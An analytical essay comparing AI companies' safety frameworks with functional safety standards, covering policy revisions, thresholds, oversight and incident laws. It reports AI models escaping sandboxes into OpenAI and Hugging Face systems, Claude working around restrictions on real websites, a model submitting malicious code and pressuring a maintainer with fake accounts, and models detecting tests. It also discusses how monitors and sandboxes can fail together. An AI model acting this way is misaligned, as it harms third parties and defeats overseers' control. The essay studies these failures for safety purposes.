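| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Safeguards Reports; research categories for dangers it does not yet track | Four risk levels cut to two, High and Critical; persuasion no longer tracked; requirements may change if a rival releases a risky model without safeguards | Other company policies cover persuasion |
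| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Thresholds for misuse and for autonomous models | — | — |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Models that deceive their developers; security advice for each threshold | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Some safeguards help little unless everyone adopts them |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; models that resist control or shutdown | — | — |

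Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, while IEC 61508 will have had two revisions in about 28 years. Frequent revision lets a company correct a bad rule before it does much harm, but it also makes it easy to relax a rule that has become inconvenient.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed its own lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area it had not designed the tests to show the sixfold margin in computing power that the policy required between a warning sign and real danger. The new version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the margin.

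Few companies publish such a list, and a margin offers no protection if nobody can calculate it. Still, the company that missed the deadline also decided that the deadline was too short. In an ISO or IEC vote, a minority of countries could have blocked the change.

The promise to pause changed the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

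Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. In one, it has a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, and no competitor is close behind. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. The promise does not cover a close race against less careful companies, which is the case Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In April the company added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause in that case too.

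Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. That may well be true, but any developer can make the same argument about its rivals. By February 2026 all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, so each framework now offers less protection when competitors cut corners on safety.

### Hazards and attackers

Unlike early functional safety standards, the AI developers' frameworks covered harm without malfunction from the start. A model that gives a correct recipe for a nerve agent is working as its training shaped it to work, so a rule limited to malfunctions would miss the danger. ISO needed a second standard to address this kind of harm.

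AI developers' frameworks also covered attackers from the beginning. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 left out precautions against unauthorised people, but Anthropic's first policy included safeguards against misuse and the theft of model weights. Since May 2025, however, the ASL-3 security rules have excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

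OpenAI's first version also included safety drills to test the company's response to an emergency, and a dedicated team to oversee the technical work. An online commentary, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, described both as good for safety culture. It also argued that OpenAI's plan to test after each doubling of computing power was better than Anthropic's plan to test after each fourfold increase, because a model can gain a new ability before computing power has quadrupled.

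In other ways the scope is narrow. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as a threat to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves everything else to its usage rules and other research. The exclusion is deliberate, like ISO's sentence on nominal performance, and reasonable as long as the other documents adequately cover the remaining risks. Another early commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, judged that neither company's framework was complete, "but neither claims to be".

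The early thresholds mostly concerned what outsiders might do with a model after its release or theft. Developers paid less attention to what a model might do inside the company during training and testing. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, only models at the Critical threshold required safeguards during development regardless of plans for release.

### What the thresholds measure

Each safety integrity level (SIL) has a target failure rate, but an AI Safety Level (ASL), despite the similar name, is a set of safeguards with no rate attached. This avoids the false precision that led engineers to treat a SIL as a measurement of their software. Anthropic's term still caused a similar but smaller confusion, because until October 2024 "ASL" could mean either a model or the safeguards around it. The second version of Anthropic's policy limits the term to safeguards, much as the IEC added a note in 2010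 that a SIL is not a property of a component.

A threshold without a number can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended.

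The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. In February 2026 Anthropic described it as AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the output of researchers. In April the company chose the first meaning. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

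In July Anthropic revised the definition again to cover the case where AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. If progress without AI would have fallen to threefold a year and AI tools restore it to ninefold, the tools have a large effect, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic made this choice because it wants to catch the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing. Under this definition, the company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the threshold.

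Many AI safety tests have a related weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published benchmarks and compared them with the way functional safety handles risk. It found that 79% mainly report a pass or fail rate, usually without a margin of error, and 81% look only for dangers that researchers already know. Only 34% state which risks they leave out.

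A pass rate also ignores how often a dangerous request occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests of a given kind that a model answers by that kind's share of all requests. In their data, an older Claude model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which were 0.05% of all requests, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which were 5.9%. The formula gives about one answered self-harm request per 91,000 requests and one answered request for sexual content per 110. (The paper prints about one in 830 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but the exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The calculation would also have to include severity, since one answer about a weapon could matter more than many answers about other subjects.

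### Who judges, and who records the reasons

AI developers apply their own safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, a designated officer approves decisions on developing and deploying models and interprets the policy. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires safety assessors to be more independent as the risk rises, and at the highest levels to come from a separate organisation.

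Anthropic has introduced some outside review. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, outside experts must review its risk reports in certain circumstances, chiefly once a model reaches the threshold for automated research. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can ask for such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. That check does not cover whether the procedures kept anyone safe, so it resembles an audit more than a functional safety assessment.

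The developers did much better at recording the reasons for changes. The committee that wrote DO-178C did not finish its rationale in time to use it in the revision, but Anthropic's change log explains most changes in the version that makes them, and the company publishes redlines of several versions. An outsider can see that Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because the company could not calculate it, and can judge whether that reason was good enough. However, Anthropic is an interested party, and its explanations include little about any alternatives it rejected.

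### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced so that the tests would reveal the full danger. The models got around the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

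At the time of the incident, OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical threshold, so the framework's rule on safeguards during development did not apply. The company gave its model Astra that rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

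OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also strengthened the sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run code, and expanded its monitoring. Until then it had concentrated on monitoring the uses it considered most dangerous, rather than every test and training run in which models used tools. Astra's monitors now cover all tool use, and monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

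The speed of the response matters as much as its coverage. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something suspicious, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within the next 30 minutes. A model that acts every five seconds can take 720 actions in that hour. The shutdown valve on the pressure vessel had two seconds to act, a limit engineers set by working out how fast the pressure could rise.

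OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades that followed the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. The pause lasted until 1 October. On 23 October, the company announced that training and internal use had resumed (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

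OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's new arrangements. Frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person or program must still notice the problem and give the order.

Anthropic had similar trouble. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

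The companies changed their practices within weeks of these incidents, much faster than accidents have ever changed DO-178 or IEC 61508. The frameworks changed more slowly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its framework outdated, although the company said more mildly that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. OpenAI introduced the new rules on sandboxes and monitoring outside the framework and promised to add them to a later version. Similarly, the 737 MAX crashes led to changes in the aircraft but not in DO-178C.

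### Safety cases for AI

OpenAI also responded by adopting the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed as one way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, applies the idea before release. The company now thinks that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A case that a run will not harm anyone outside the company might need to show that:

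- the sandbox holds when skilled attackers, including other models, try to get out;
- the monitors notice attempts that testers have planted;
- staff can stop the run before an escape does damage;
- the version that the testers examined is the one in use.

Each claim needs evidence that others can check, and a gap is easier to see in a claim than in a list of safeguards. Such an argument might have exposed the unmonitored test runs, because a reviewer could have asked which runs the claim about monitors covered.

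OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of model ability brings unplanned complexity. Unlike a safety case for a finished aircraft design, one for a training run has to cover a model that changes during the run and may acquire abilities it lacked when the engineers wrote the argument.

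### Models that recognise a test

Functional safety also assumes that being tested does not change how a system behaves, which is so obvious that its standards hardly need to state it. A test may reproduce real conditions poorly, as with the software that had a hidden dependence on GPS. But a valve does not stick less often because an inspector is present, and a program given the same inputs from the same starting state gives the same result whether or not it is being tested.

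The well-known exception is software written to cheat. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution during them. An engineer had put that behaviour into the code, where a reviewer with access could have found it.

An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anybody intending it, and its weights contain no line of code that would reveal this to a reviewer. Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

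The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published evidence of this in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the situation with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested.

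Those two results are hard to separate. In an invented example, an older model attacks in 20 of 100 replays and a newer one in 5 of 100, which looks like a fourfold improvement. But if the newer model mentioned a test in 60 of its replays and never attacked in those, it attacked in 5 of the other 40, or 12.5%, and the improvement is much smaller. Even 12.5% could be too low, since a model may suspect a test without saying so.

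The model's belief that it was being tested may not fully explain its attacks. When the institute told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. Either the model did not believe this or it would have attacked a real person.

The statistical methods that work for a reactor's shutdown software are much less useful for AI models. Showing with 95% confidence that a model attacks in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an attack. But if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the result applies only to tests.

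Making tests more realistic is an obvious remedy, but the institute's own incident shows that it can be risky, because the test had live internet access and a real target. After their incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic cut off internet access for much of this work, which makes accidents less likely but may also make a test easier for a model to recognise.

Developers can instead keep monitoring models after the tests end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two lines of defence: training that helps produce a model with the right aims, and measures such as monitoring and access control that limit the harm if the training fails. Some of OpenAI's monitors examine the model's internal activity, so they do not depend only on what it writes. Under Anthropic's policy for models that can automate research, analysts should also consider whether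 AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since such systems may by then be doing much of the analysis.

### Incident reports and audits in state law

Aviation spreads news of faults through service bulletins and airworthiness directives. Three US states are creating the beginnings of such a channel for AI.

| Law | In force | Incident reports | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | None required |
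| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | Independent, every year from 2028 |

All three laws make large developers publish safety frameworks. The New York law applies to those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, with fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

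How much others learn depends on what counts as an incident. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, some thefts of model weights, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, except in evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. An episode like the one at Hugging Face, in which models broke out during a test and hurt nobody, might fall outside the definition. California will publish yearly summaries without company names, which protects firms that report but gives other engineers few technical details.

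A deadline also helps only after a company has noticed an incident. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. A 72-hour rule would have shortened only the time between detection and reporting.

Auditors need a text that different people read in the same way, so they will face the problem that the 1999 survey found with DO-178B. If they check a company against its own framework, a vague framework will be easier to satisfy than a strict one. Companies also have more than one text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets legal requirements and overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. However, it may define catastrophic risk differently, and it depends on legal limits for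 computing power. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document.

### Whether the comparison misleads

There are serious reasons not to judge AI frameworks by functional safety standards. Engineers can specify what a shutdown system must do, fix its design and then test it, whereas a general-purpose model has no complete specification and its successor may be released within months. A framework is also one company's policy, closer to a refinery's own safety manual than to an international standard, and its early versions were not presented as rules for a whole industry.

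Anthropic's argument about competitors points to another difference. A weak shutdown system at one refinery does not make pressure vessels at other refineries more likely to burst, but a dangerous AI model from one developer can harm people who have never used it, including the customers of more careful developers. Much of functional safety assumes that a company that controls its own system has controlled the risk.

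The last point is weaker than it looks, because refineries compete too. A plant would save money by skipping its shutdown system, but regulators prevent this by holding every plant to similar requirements. Anthropic itself concludes that the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

The other objections apply mainly to the model. The safeguards around it are more ordinary engineering. A sandbox has a defined function, keeping a program contained, and so does a monitor. Suppose that models try to leave the sandbox in one run out of 1,000, that the sandbox fails on one attempt in 100, and that the monitor misses one escape in ten. A million runs would then produce ten escapes, one of them unnoticed. A plant engineer would recognise this calculation and ask whether the sandbox and the monitor fail independently.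 A model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be skilled enough to avoid the monitor, and then all ten escapes could go unnoticed.
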